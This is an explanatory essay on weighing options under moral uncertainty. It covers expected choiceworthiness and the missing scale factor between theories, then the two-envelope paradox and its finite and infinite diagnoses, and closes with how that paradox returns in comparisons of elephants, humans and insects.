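# Two-envelope reasoning and the weighing of outcomes under rival moral theories

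## What does it mean to weigh outcomes under rival moral theories?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. Someone may know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know whether they owe it to strangers. Philosophers who study how to act under moral uncertainty often propose a kind of averaging, borrowed from the standard treatment of risky choices. They take an option's value under each moral theory the person finds at all plausible, and weight it by how likely that theory is to be correct. A moral theory here means a complete view that ranks options and, if it is cardinal, also specifies how much better one is than another. But each theory measures value on its own scale, and the rate at which one scale converts into another can change which option comes out best. This resembles the two-envelope paradox, in which a faulty calculation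 seems to justify swapping one of two indistinguishable envelopes of money for the other.

### A choice on which two theories conflict

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give much of the money away and is unsure who has the best claim to it. On an impartial view, the money should go wherever it most effectively promotes wellbeing and relieves suffering, which the winner takes to be the charity Malaria Consortium. On a family view, people have special obligations to those closest to them, and the money should give a few relatives financial security. The two views conflict over which option is better. They also differ over how much hangs on the choice: on the impartial view the charity is far better, while on the family view the relatives come out only a little ahead. Makins gives the options these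 scores:

| | Impartial view (credence 0.4) | Family view (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Give to Malaria Consortium | 1000 | 40 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 |

The scores stand for choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The top row shows the winner's credence that each moral theory is correct, which leans towards the family view, but not heavily.

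### Expected value

Suppose a stall sells tickets for £1, and each ticket pays £10 if a die lands on six. The buyer loses the pound five times in six. The ticket is still a good buy because its expected value (each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, then summed) is 1/6 × £10 + 5/6 × £0, or about £1.67. Someone who bought hundreds of tickets would collect roughly that much per ticket.

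Decision theorists extend this from money to whatever an agent has reason to care about, and they call the quantity utility. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a medical case that shows why the extension matters. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 100 to a full cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though A is certain not to be the best drug for this patient. If she instead chose whatever was most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or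 C.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morals

Jill lacks a fact that a laboratory could in principle supply. The lottery winner may know all the facts about malaria and the relatives' finances and still be no closer to a decision.

Many practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to buy eggs from caged hens may wonder how much a hen feels, which is a question about nervous systems and behaviour. They may also wonder how much that feeling should count beside a person's wish for cheaper eggs, which no further study of hens would answer. The two uncertainties are easy to confuse because "I don't know how much the hen matters" can express either one. Anyone who proposes averaging has to defend treating them the same way.

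### What kind of number is choiceworthiness?

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate a meaningful average. For example, one gamble might give equal chances of outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and another equal chances of outcomes labelled 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the labels record only the order of the outcomes, we can relabel the top outcome 10 without changing what the labels represent. The second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

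The averaging needs at least an interval scale, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens described in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) as part of his classification of measurements. His example was temperature. Centigrade and Fahrenheit each have a zero set by convention, and an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one into the other, in this case F = 1.8C + 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. It means nothing to call 40°C "twice as hot" as 20°C, since 104 is not twice 68. But the step from 20°C to 40°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. The conversion preserves ratios of differences but changes the size of a degree, and no fact about heat makes the Celsius degree the right one.

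A conversion of this form, with a > 0, is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every score by a positive number and then adds a constant.

The usual way to give a moral theory an interval scale is to use preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far apart the three options are, we offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Scores of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this, and so do scores of 1, 4 and 5.

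The same construction works for a moral theory that ranks risky options as well as certain ones, provided its ranking satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Many moral outlooks do not meet these conditions. Makins observes that the Ten Commandments attach no score to keeping the Sabbath and imply no ranking of options by how fully they satisfy the list. The averaging cannot be done for such views without some further device. The problem of units arises for the theories that do meet the conditions.

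The unit matters little within one theory. Suppose the lottery winner has a third option, a local hospice that scores 505 on the impartial view. That is exactly halfway between the relatives at 10 and the charity at 1,000, so on that view, funding the hospice is exactly as good as tossing a coin between the other two. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives 10,000, 505,000 and 1,000,000. The charity still comes first, and the hospice is still halfway, so it is still exactly as good as the coin toss. Someone certain of the impartial view would act the same way with either set of numbers, in risky choices as well as safe ones.

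### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

With credences and choiceworthiness scores in hand, the averaging proposal is short to state. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where P(Tⱼ) is the agent's credence in theory j and CWⱼ(A) is the score of A on that theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule of choosing the option for which this sum is highest. In the lottery winner's case the charity gets 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. MEC favours the charity, against the theory the winner thinks more likely.

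One argument for the rule is that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. People are unsure about the weather, elections and financial markets, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues ask why moral propositions should be the exception. An obvious objection is that moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, are necessary. If a moral theory is true, it could not have been false, so it seems odd to speak of a 40% chance that it holds. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of a bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Whether it is a 7 is a necessary matter, but a person who has not looked it up should have a credence of 0.1 that it is and should pay up to ten cents for the bet. They concede that this conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth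 a probability of 1, but anyone who wants to make sense of uncertainty in mathematics faces the same problem.

Their other example is harder to answer. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her uncertainty is factual, about which experiences chickens are capable of, or moral, about which attributes make something a person in the sense that matters. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to eat, which seems bizarre.

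Some philosophers accept the bizarre result, or something close to it. They hold a view sometimes called externalism, on which what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's evidence about non-moral facts, but not on their doubts about morality. Elizabeth Harman defends this view by arguing that if moral beliefs affected what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies. But a conscientious person who doesn't know which principles are true can't use this standard, and still has to choose.

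The second argument for MEC is that it is sensitive to stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% credence that members of some species have moral standing, and can benefit a human very slightly while harming members of that species on a massive scale. The simplest alternative to MEC, following whichever theory has the highest credence, would permit the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reasonably treats this as reckless. Makins compares it to driving without a seatbelt because a crash is improbable.

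Stakes also explain why the best choice can be wrong according to every theory. MacAskill and colleagues give a moral counterpart to Jill's dilemma, in which a doctor divides her credence equally between the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and the view that it has significant value. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems to be the sensible hedge, but a rule that always picks some theory's top option can never select it.

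The parity argument supports only a conditional claim, that if maximising expected value is the right response to factual risk, it is also the right response to moral risk. Someone who thinks agents may give extra weight to bad outcomes under factual risk would allow the same under moral risk, and MacAskill and colleagues say they are open to this. The argument also assumes that the scores of different theories are comparable. Jill's case satisfies this assumption. She is unsure which drug kills, but a death is worth −100 whichever drug causes it, because one scale of value covers every possibility she considers. When the uncertainty is about the scale of value itself, there may be no common scale.

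### The missing scale factors

If we multiply the family view's scores in the lottery winner's case by 100 and leave the impartial view's alone, nothing changes within the family view, as with the hospice. The relatives are still somewhat ahead of the charity, now by 6000 to 4000. But the expected choiceworthiness of the charity is now 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 4000 = 2800, and that of the family is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6000 = 3604. MEC now favours the family, even though the credences and each theory's ranking of every option and every gamble are the same as before.

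The exact point of reversal is easy to find. Let k be the scale factor, the number by which the family view's original scores are to be multiplied before they join the impartial view's in the sum. The charity leads by 990 on the impartial view and trails by 20k on the family view, so it wins when

0.4 × 990 > 0.6 × 20k

that is, when k is less than 33. At exactly 33 the options tie, and above it the family wins. Added constants make no difference, since adding 500 to both of the family view's scores raises both totals by 300. The whole dispute between the two recommendations comes down to k. Makins's original table in effect sets k at 1, and neither theory contains that figure or any other.

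MacAskill and colleagues call the general form of this the arbitrary unit argument. If a theory's scores only represent how it ranks options and gambles, then the choice of unit is arbitrary, and it is meaningless to say that a unit on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another. Economists face the same problem when they compare how much outcomes matter to different people. Two travellers may rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam identically and accept the same gambles among them, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. We cannot tell from their preferences alone which of them would be more disappointed to miss it.

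For moral theories, an intertheoretic comparison would settle the matter. This is a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. In the standard trolley problem, an agent can save five people by killing one. Suppose the agent divides credence equally between utilitarianism, on which the killing saves four lives on balance, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. MEC gives an answer only if four deaths on utilitarianism are either worse or less bad than one violation of the prohibition on the rival theory. It is unclear what could make either comparison true, especially since at least one of the theories is false.

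Yet people do seem to make such comparisons and to understand them. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. She seems to be describing a change in how much is at stake, which places her old and new moral views on a single scale. A sceptic can answer that only the rank of stealing among her other acts has changed, from somewhere near jaywalking to somewhere near assault. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rank alone would not explain why it seems right to give up a small benefit to avoid a possible grave wrong, which is the intuition behind MEC. If they are right, some scale factors are better than others, but what makes them better must be something more than the order in which each theory ranks options and gambles.

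## What goes wrong in the two-envelope argument?

Two identical-looking sealed envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other. Someone picks one at random and, before opening it, may swap it for the other. They have nothing to gain by swapping, since they know the same things about both envelopes. Yet a short expected-value calculation seems to show that the other envelope is worth 25% more than the one they hold. After the swap, the same calculation seems to justify swapping back.

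The puzzle descends from a bet over neckties that the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published in 1943. Two men compare their neckties, and whoever has the better one must give it to the other. Each man reasons that the bet favours him because he will either lose the tie he has or win a better one, but the bet cannot favour both men. The version with envelopes dates from the late 1980s, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued about it since.

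### The argument for switching

Let A be the amount in the chosen envelope and B the amount in the other. Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out the standard argument in twelve steps, but these four do most of the work:

1. A is equally likely to be the smaller amount or the larger.
2. If A is the smaller amount, the other envelope contains 2A.
3. If A is the larger amount, the other envelope contains A/2.
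4. So the expected value of the other envelope is 1/2 × 2A + 1/2 × A/2 = A + A/4 = 1.25A.

A simple calculation shows that the conclusion is wrong. If the smaller sum is s, then keeping the envelope yields s or 2s with equal probability, an average of 1.5s, and so does switching. But as Gill points out, the problem is to find the mistake in the four steps, not to prove that switching is pointless. Finding it is harder than it looks because reasoning of the same form is often correct.

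In *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, de Canson describes a case where the argument for switching works. You have £2 in your envelope, and someone then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put £4 or £1 in the other. Switching gains you £2 on heads and loses you £1 on tails, so you should switch. The other envelope has an expected value of £2.50, which is 1.25 times the amount in yours. The calculation works because A, the amount in your envelope, is £2 however the coin lands, whereas in the original puzzle A stands for different amounts in the two possible outcomes.

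### One letter, two amounts

Suppose the envelopes contain £10 and £20. If the chooser has the smaller sum, A is £10 and switching gains £10. If the chooser has the larger sum, A is £20 and switching loses £10. In the argument for switching, the gain is written as A and the loss as A/2, which makes the gain look twice as big as the loss. The two are equal, because A is £10 in the first case and £20 in the second.

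Things are a little more complicated when the chooser doesn't know which two sums are in play. Let the pair be (£10, £20) or (£20, £40), with equal probability. The chooser then holds one of three amounts:

| Amount held | Probability | Other envelope | Expected gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 1/4 | £20 | +£10 |
| £20 | 1/2 | £10 or £40, equally likely | +£5 |
| £40 | 1/4 | £20 | −£20 |

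The argument for switching is right if the chooser finds £20, because the other envelope then has an expected value of £25. At £10 the argument understates the gain from switching, which is £10, and at £40 it is badly wrong, because switching loses £20. Averaged over all three amounts, the expected gain is 1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × 5 − 1/4 × 20 = 0. The chooser holds an amount that favours switching three-quarters of the time, but the loss in the remaining quarter cancels the gains.

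Gill finds that statisticians and philosophers tend to disagree about which of the four steps is at fault, because they read the calculation differently. Statisticians usually take it to be about the other envelope's expected value given a particular amount in the chosen one. On that reading, the argument is wrong to use a probability of 1/2 throughout, because the chance that the other envelope holds more is 1 if the chosen envelope holds £10, 1/2 if it holds £20, and 0 if it holds £40.

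Philosophers more often take the calculation to be about the other envelope's overall expected value, averaged over the case where A is the smaller sum and the case where it is the larger. On this reading, the probabilities are right but the amounts are wrong, because A averages £15 when it is the smaller sum and £30 when it is the larger. The correct calculation is 1/2 × (2 × £15) + 1/2 × (1/2 × £30) = £22.50, which is also the expected value of the chosen envelope. Gill credits Eric Schwitzgebel and Josh Dever with the clearest statement of this diagnosis, and adds that we have no way of knowing which calculation the original arguer had in mind.

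Both diagnoses rest on Gill's theorem that the amount in the chosen envelope cannot be statistically independent of whether it is the smaller amount. The proof is short when the averages are finite. In the cases where the chosen amount, A, is larger than the other amount, B, A's average is greater than B's. Because the envelopes are interchangeable, B's average when B is smaller equals A's average when A is smaller. A's average is therefore higher when A is the larger amount than when it is the smaller. So, for at least some amounts, a chooser who sees how much is in the envelope must learn something about whether it is the larger or smaller one.

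The odds cannot be even at every amount. Even odds at £20 require the pairs (£10, £20) and (£20, £40) to be equally likely. Even odds at £40 require (£20, £40) and (£40, £80) to be equally likely, and so on without end. But infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. If the list of pairs is finite, the highest amount on it is certain to be the larger sum.

De Canson shows how easy it is to leave out the cases in which the chosen envelope holds the smallest or largest possible amount. Suppose the possible amounts are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If we count only the cases in which the chosen envelope holds 2 or 4, and the other holds half or double that, keeping averages 3 and switching averages 3.75, which is the familiar 25% gain. If we add the two missing cases, in which the chosen envelope holds 1 or 8, both options average 3.5.

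### Ratios and units

The figure of 1.25 is correct in a more careful version of the argument. The ratio B/A is 2 half the time and 1/2 the other half, so its expected value, E[B/A], is 1.25 whatever the sums are. In the example above, both envelopes have an expected value of £22.50, so E[B]/E[A] is 1 even though E[B/A] is 1.25. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, places the error in the step from E[B/A] = 1.25 to a decision. "Choose B if E[B/A] is greater than 1" is not a valid rule, because the relevant comparison is between E[B] and E[A].

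The rule also contradicts itself, because A/B has an expected value of 1.25 too. This isn't a quirk of doubling and halving. For any positive quantity X that is not constant,

E[X] × E[1/X] > 1

To see why, let Y be independent of X and have the same distribution. Then E[X] × E[1/X] equals E[X/Y], which by symmetry equals E[Y/X]. If we write r for X/Y, the product is therefore the expected value of (r + 1/r)/2. Since r + 1/r − 2 = (r − 1)²/r, this average equals 1 when r is 1 and is greater than 1 otherwise. Unless X is constant, r sometimes differs from 1, so the product is greater than 1. With X = B/A, the product is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56.

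The mistake in the two-envelope argument resembles one that people can make with exchange rates. A known exchange rate and its inverse multiply to 1, so a traveller gets the same result doing the sums in pounds or in dollars. If the rate is uncertain, the average rate and the average inverse rate are no longer inverses of each other. Someone who treats each average as a known rate can then reach opposite conclusions by starting from different currencies.

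According to Ackermans, the argument for switching uses the contents of the chosen envelope as its unit of value. The chosen envelope then always contains one unit, and the other contains 1.25 units on average. But the unit is worth less when switching gains one unit (£15 on average in the example) than when switching loses half a unit (£30 on average).

A unit can vary without causing a problem. People budget in dollars even though the value of a dollar changes. Suppose we measure each envelope as a share of the total, A + B. Each envelope is equally likely to hold 1/3 or 2/3 of the total, so each has an expected share of 1/2. Measuring in shares gives the right answer, even though the total varies between £30 and £60, because the total averages £45 whether the chosen envelope is the smaller or the larger.

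Ackermans generalises this into a condition that guarantees a unit is safe to use. It must be possible to divide the possibilities into groups so that, within each group, each option is worth a fixed number of units, and the unit must have the same average size, finite and not zero, in every group. Expected values in that unit are then the true expected values divided by this average size. The total in the two envelopes meets the condition, but the amount in the chosen envelope does not.

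One might try to get round the condition by letting x be the amount actually in the chosen envelope, whatever that is. There is only one such amount, so x cannot vary, and the other envelope contains either 2x or x/2. Ackermans accepts the arithmetic here too, but objects that it leaves out the chooser's uncertainty about x. That would sometimes be harmless, as when someone only wants to know whether the President of the European Commission is a woman and can ignore who the President is. With the envelopes, though, the size of x affects what switching is worth. Switching gains £1 if x is £1 and that is the lowest possible amount, but loses £100 if x is £200 and that is the highest.

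So a valid calculation needs a unit that means the same in every possibility it covers, or at least one whose average size is the same in each. Pounds meet this requirement for the envelopes, but someone unsure which moral theory is right may have no such unit.

### When the expectations are infinite

If the expected amounts in the two envelopes are finite, they are equal by symmetry, so the expected gain from switching is zero. Chalmers (1994) proves in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* that the gains calculated at each possible amount must then also average to zero, as they did with £10, £20 and £40.

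But a legitimate probability distribution can have an infinite expected value. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, showed that the paradox can arise even for someone who assigns probabilities to the sums in advance, contrary to what some philosophers had suggested. In his standard example, the smaller sum is 2ⁿ pounds with probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is £1 with probability 1/3, £2 with probability 2/9, £4 with probability 4/27, and so on. The probabilities of all the possible sums add up to 1.

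Someone who finds £1 should clearly switch, since the other envelope must contain £2. Someone who finds £4 has either the larger half of (£2, £4) or the smaller half of (£4, £8). The first pair has probability 2/9 and the second 4/27, which is a ratio of 3 to 2. The other envelope therefore contains £2 with probability 3/5 and £8 with probability 2/5, and its expected value is 3/5 × £2 + 2/5 × £8 = £4.40. The same odds hold at every amount a above £1, giving

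3/5 × a/2 + 2/5 × 2a = 1.1a

So switching looks better by a tenth at every amount above £1, and better still at £1. Neither of the earlier mistakes explains this, because the probabilities are correct for each amount and the calculation is in pounds throughout. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, describes the essence of the paradox as a conflict between the claim that switching has a positive expected gain whatever amount a player finds and the claim that switching can offer no systematic advantage, because the procedure for filling the envelopes is symmetrical.

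Capping the amounts removes the conflict. Suppose we keep only Broome's first three pairs, (£1, £2), (£2, £4) and (£4, £8), in their original proportions of 9 to 6 to 4. Since the chooser may hold either envelope of each pair, this gives 38 equally likely cases. Switching gains a total of £9 across the cases where the chooser holds £1, £3 where they hold £2 and £4 where they hold £4. It loses £16 where they hold £8, so the overall total is zero. A higher cap adds amounts at which switching gains on average, but it also increases the loss at the largest amount by exactly enough to cancel the added gains. Without a cap, there is no largest amount and so no loss there to offset the gains.

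Without a cap, the expected amounts are also infinite. Each time n increases by one, the smaller sum doubles but its probability falls by only a third, so each value of n contributes 4/3 times as much to the expected smaller sum as the value before it.

### Chalmers and the failure of dominance

Chalmers first thought that infinity fully explained the paradox. If both expected values are infinite, each can equal 1.1 times the other without contradiction. He later decided that this resolved the numerical problem but not the problem of what to choose. The chooser still knows that they will want to switch whatever amount they find, so it is unclear why they shouldn't switch before looking.

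Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, answers with a variant in which neither sum is set at double or half the other. For each envelope separately, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and puts in £2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. The expected value of each envelope is 1/2 × £2 + 1/4 × £4 + 1/8 × £8 + …, which is infinite because every term is £1. Any sum the chooser finds will be finite, so they will always prefer the sealed envelope, even though the two envelopes were exactly alike before the chooser looked.

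Chalmers concludes that we cannot infer "switching is better" from "switching is better given each possible amount". This inference is a form of dominance reasoning, which is usually safe, but it fails here because the overall expected gain from switching is an infinite series whose positive terms add up to infinity and whose negative terms add up to minus infinity. Every group of terms is positive if we group them by the amount in the chosen envelope, but negative if we group them by the amount in the other envelope. Since the original series has no sum, we cannot use it to decide which grouping to trust.

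Ackermans reaches much the same view by separating five versions of the infinite argument. One rests on a mathematical error, the inference that E[B] is greater than E[A] when both are infinite. The other four need an extra principle to get from the calculation to a decision. One such principle is that the value a person places on an option now should match the value they expect to place on it later. The chooser expects to favour switching after looking, but this isn't the same as expecting to gain by switching now. Ackermans takes the paradox as a reason to doubt such principles, which seems more sensible than concluding that the chooser should swap identical envelopes.

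Chalmers acknowledges a gap in this diagnosis. Dominance reasoning is plausibly valid in some cases with infinite expected values, and the diagnosis leaves open which ones.

### Clark and Shackel's symmetry argument

Clark and Shackel had already described such a case in *The Two-envelope Paradox* in 2000. They begin with a distribution on which the average gain from switching appears to be finite. The smaller sum is £2ⁿ, with probability 1/6 for n = 0 and, for each later n, half the previous probability plus (1/4)ⁿ. If we calculate the expected gain for each amount in the chosen envelope and average the results, they converge to a gain of 7/12 of a pound. Grouping the same possibilities by the amount in the other envelope gives a loss of 7/12 of a pound, and grouping them by the total in both envelopes gives zero.

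They then change the setup by filling the first envelope from the same distribution of amounts and only afterwards putting half or double that sum in the second, at the same odds as before. Switching is now rational, with an average gain of 7/12 of a pound. Neither envelope has a finite expected value in either version, so infinite expected values alone cannot explain why switching is pointless in the first version but rational in the second.

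Clark and Shackel argue that a calculation has to respect the symmetry of the set-up. In the standard puzzle, when the envelopes contain £4 and £8, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose £4. Grouping outcomes by the total in the two envelopes keeps each gain with its matching loss. If we group them by the chosen envelope's contents instead, the running total always includes one gain without its matching loss, however many terms we add.

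Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, object that Clark and Shackel's solution goes beyond standard decision theory. In these cases, the terms of the expected gain from switching, E[B − A], can be rearranged to give any answer. The expected gain is therefore undefined on the standard definition, and the theory does not rank the options. They also find the appeal to symmetry unnecessary. If symmetry shows that the envelopes are equally good, we can say so directly, without using it to choose between infinite series.

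In their reply, *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, Clark and Shackel point out that E[B − A] is also undefined when the second envelope is filled after the first. A theory that yields no recommendation whenever this quantity is undefined therefore yields none in this case, even though the right choice is clear. They argue that we should group possibilities by the causal structure of the situation, meaning how the sums got into the envelopes.

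The two sides also disagree about what to do after opening the envelope. Meacham and Weisberg recommend switching, because once the chooser has seen £4, only two possibilities remain and the expected gain is finite. Clark and Shackel think the chooser should stay indifferent unless they find £1, because a general policy of looking and then switching brings no benefit on average. Meacham and Weisberg have the stronger argument here. With Broome's distribution, someone who finds £4 is choosing between £4 and a gamble worth £4.40, and it is hard to see why sums that turned out not to be in the envelope should count against the gamble. But Clark and Shackel's two-stage case still needs an answer, because calling the expected gain undefined doesn't resolve it.

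None of this reopens the finite puzzle. Clark and Shackel say in their reply that "everybody agrees that the finite cases are solved". Everybody does agree on the advice, but Gill's comparison shows that people still describe the mistake in different ways.

### Indifference without a distribution

In *Envelopes and Indifference*, Priest and Restall (2008) assume no particular distribution of sums. They trace the conflicting answers to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. People apply it to different sets of possibilities without noticing that each set fits a different way of filling the envelopes. If someone picks two sums and a coin decides which envelope gets which, switching is pointless. If someone fills the chosen envelope first and a coin decides whether the other gets half or double that sum,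 switching is right. If they fill the other envelope first, keeping is right. A chooser who doesn't know which method was used has no more reason to switch than to keep.

The conclusion is sensible, but there are more than three ways to fill two envelopes. For instance, someone might flip one coin to choose which envelope to fill first, and a second to choose whether the other gets half or double that amount. There are infinitely many such methods, so they can't all have the same positive probability.

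The argument can also be made without counting methods. For every situation in which switching has the higher expected value, there is a mirror-image situation in which the chooser picked the other envelope and keeping has the higher expected value. Since the chooser had no reason to pick one envelope over the other, they should give the two situations equal credence, and so be indifferent between keeping and switching. This version doesn't require probabilities for the sums, which helps when nobody knows how the money was chosen. But it doesn't identify the faulty step in the argument for switching under Broome's distribution, so someone convinced by it still has to decide which principle about infinite expectations to give up.

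## Why does the paradox return when the uncertainty is moral?

Counting both envelopes in pounds solves the finite puzzle. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a choice that produces the same arithmetic but has no common unit like pounds. The person choosing knows all the relevant facts about two kinds of animal and is unsure only how much each should count.

### Two elephants and one human

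Two elephants and a human are about to suffer a temporary pain, and you can spare either the elephants or the human, but not both. You divide your credence equally between two moral theories. On the head-counting theory, every individual's pain matters equally, so sparing the elephants is twice as good as sparing the human. On the neuron theory, an individual matters in proportion to the number of neurons in its brain. If an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, sparing both elephants is only half as good as sparing the human.

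Tomasik took this ratio from an old estimate of 23 billion neurons for an elephant and 85 billion for a human. He notes that the elephant figure is wrong and that a better estimate is 257 billion neurons, 98% of them in the cerebellum. He keeps the old ratio so that the example still works.

Suppose you measure everything in human units, so that sparing the human is worth 1 on both theories. Sparing the elephants is then worth 2 on the head-counting theory and 1/2 on the neuron theory. If you give each theory a probability of 1/2, the expected value of sparing the elephants is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25, which is greater than 1, so you should spare them.

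But you could just as well give the value 1 to sparing the two elephants. Sparing the human is then worth 1/2 on the head-counting theory and 2 on the neuron theory, so its expected value is 1.25, and you should spare the human. Your credences and each theory's ranking of the options haven't changed. As with the envelopes, whichever option you give the value 1, the other looks 25% better.

The disagreement comes down to one number, as it did for the lottery winner. Let the head-counting scores be 2 for the elephants and 1 for the human, and let the neuron theory's scores be 1/2 and 1, both multiplied by a scale factor k. The expected values are

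Elephants: 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × k/2 = 1 + k/4

H: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × k = 1/2 + k/2

The elephants win if k is less than 2, and the human wins if it is more.

| What the two theories are assumed to share | k | Two elephants | One human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of sparing a human | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| The value of sparing all three | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The value of sparing an elephant | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

In elephant units k is 4, because a human is worth one elephant on the head-counting theory and four on the neuron theory.

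The middle row comes from the zero-one rule, which gives each theory's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Here the worst outcome is that all three suffer and the best is that none do. Sparing the elephants scores 2/3 on the head-counting theory and 1/3 on the neuron theory, while sparing the human scores 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. Each option averages 1/2, so under this rule we should be indifferent between them.

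Tomasik doesn't endorse the rule in general. If someone is unsure whether only their own welfare matters or every animal on Earth's does, the rule would probably favor selfish acts, since it is much easier to move one person a tenth of the way towards their best possible life than to do the same for all animals.

Neither theory limits k to the range from 1 to 4. If we multiply the neuron theory's scores by 1,000, the human's expected value is 500.5 and the elephants' is 251. The neuron theory still favours the human by two to one.

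Changing the credences changes the value of k at which the result reverses. With a credence of p in the head-counting theory, the elephants win when k is less than 2p/(1 − p). They win in human units if p is above 1/3, but in elephant units only if p is above 2/3. The choice of unit therefore changes the result only when p is between these two values. Adding a third elephant would also end the conflict at even credences, because it raises the critical value of k from 2 to 8. But agreement between two units is weak evidence that an option is best, because a third unit might put k at 1,000.

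### From wagers about insects to envelopes

The problem first came up in an argument about very small brains. Suppose we aren't sure whether an insect's experiences matter as much as a human's or far less. There are so many insects that, if their experiences matter as much, the world contains vastly more that is good or bad than we would otherwise think. More would then be at stake, so it seems we should act as though insects matter equally. This argument is called Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, because it relies mostly on the size of the stakes.

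In 2009 someone writing as DanielLC pointed out to Tomasik that the argument can be reversed. We can hold the value of an insect fixed and ask whether humans matter equally or far more. If they matter far more, the world again contains more value than we would otherwise think, so we should act as though humans come first. Carl Shulman suggested the comparison with the two envelopes in 2013.

In practice the second wager has less effect than the first. Earth has more insect neurons than human ones, so insects would still take priority if moral weight were proportional to neurons. The wager becomes much stronger if weight might grow with the square of the neuron count, or exponentially. But on the most extreme of these views, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other people combined.

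The same reversal can occur without any disagreement about animals. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. Tomasik imagines a universe that splits into 1,000 equal branches by tomorrow, and a choice between a benefit of 2 today and a benefit of 1 tomorrow in every branch. Each branch might matter as much as the original universe, or the branches might share the original's importance between them. Give each view a credence of 1/2. If we set the original universe's importance at 1, acting tomorrow is worth 1,000 or 1, an average of 500.5, which is more than the 2 from acting today. If we set a branch's importance at 1, acting today is worth 2 or 2,000, an average of 1,001, which is more than the 1,000 from acting tomorrow.

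An argument that relies on large numbers doesn't always have this flaw. If we already accept a rate at which insect suffering trades against human suffering, we can multiply by the number of insects and compare the totals. The flaw appears when we average over different rates.

### When only the facts are uncertain

Suppose someone accepts a single theory on which pleasure is the number of neurons firing per second in certain regions of the brain. This person can create either one happy human or two happy elephants, who will live for a minute and then painlessly vanish. Scientists have studied human brains in detail and know that the human would score 1. They know less about elephants, and think the two elephants together are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants have an expected score of 1.25, so this person should create the elephants.

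The reverse calculation now fails. If the elephants score 2, the human is worth half as much as they are, and choosing the human loses 1. If the elephants score 1/2, the human is worth twice as much, and choosing the human gains 1/2. These outcomes are equally likely, so choosing the human loses 0.25 on average. The case has the same structure as de Canson's, in which you know what your own envelope holds and a coin toss decides what goes into the other.

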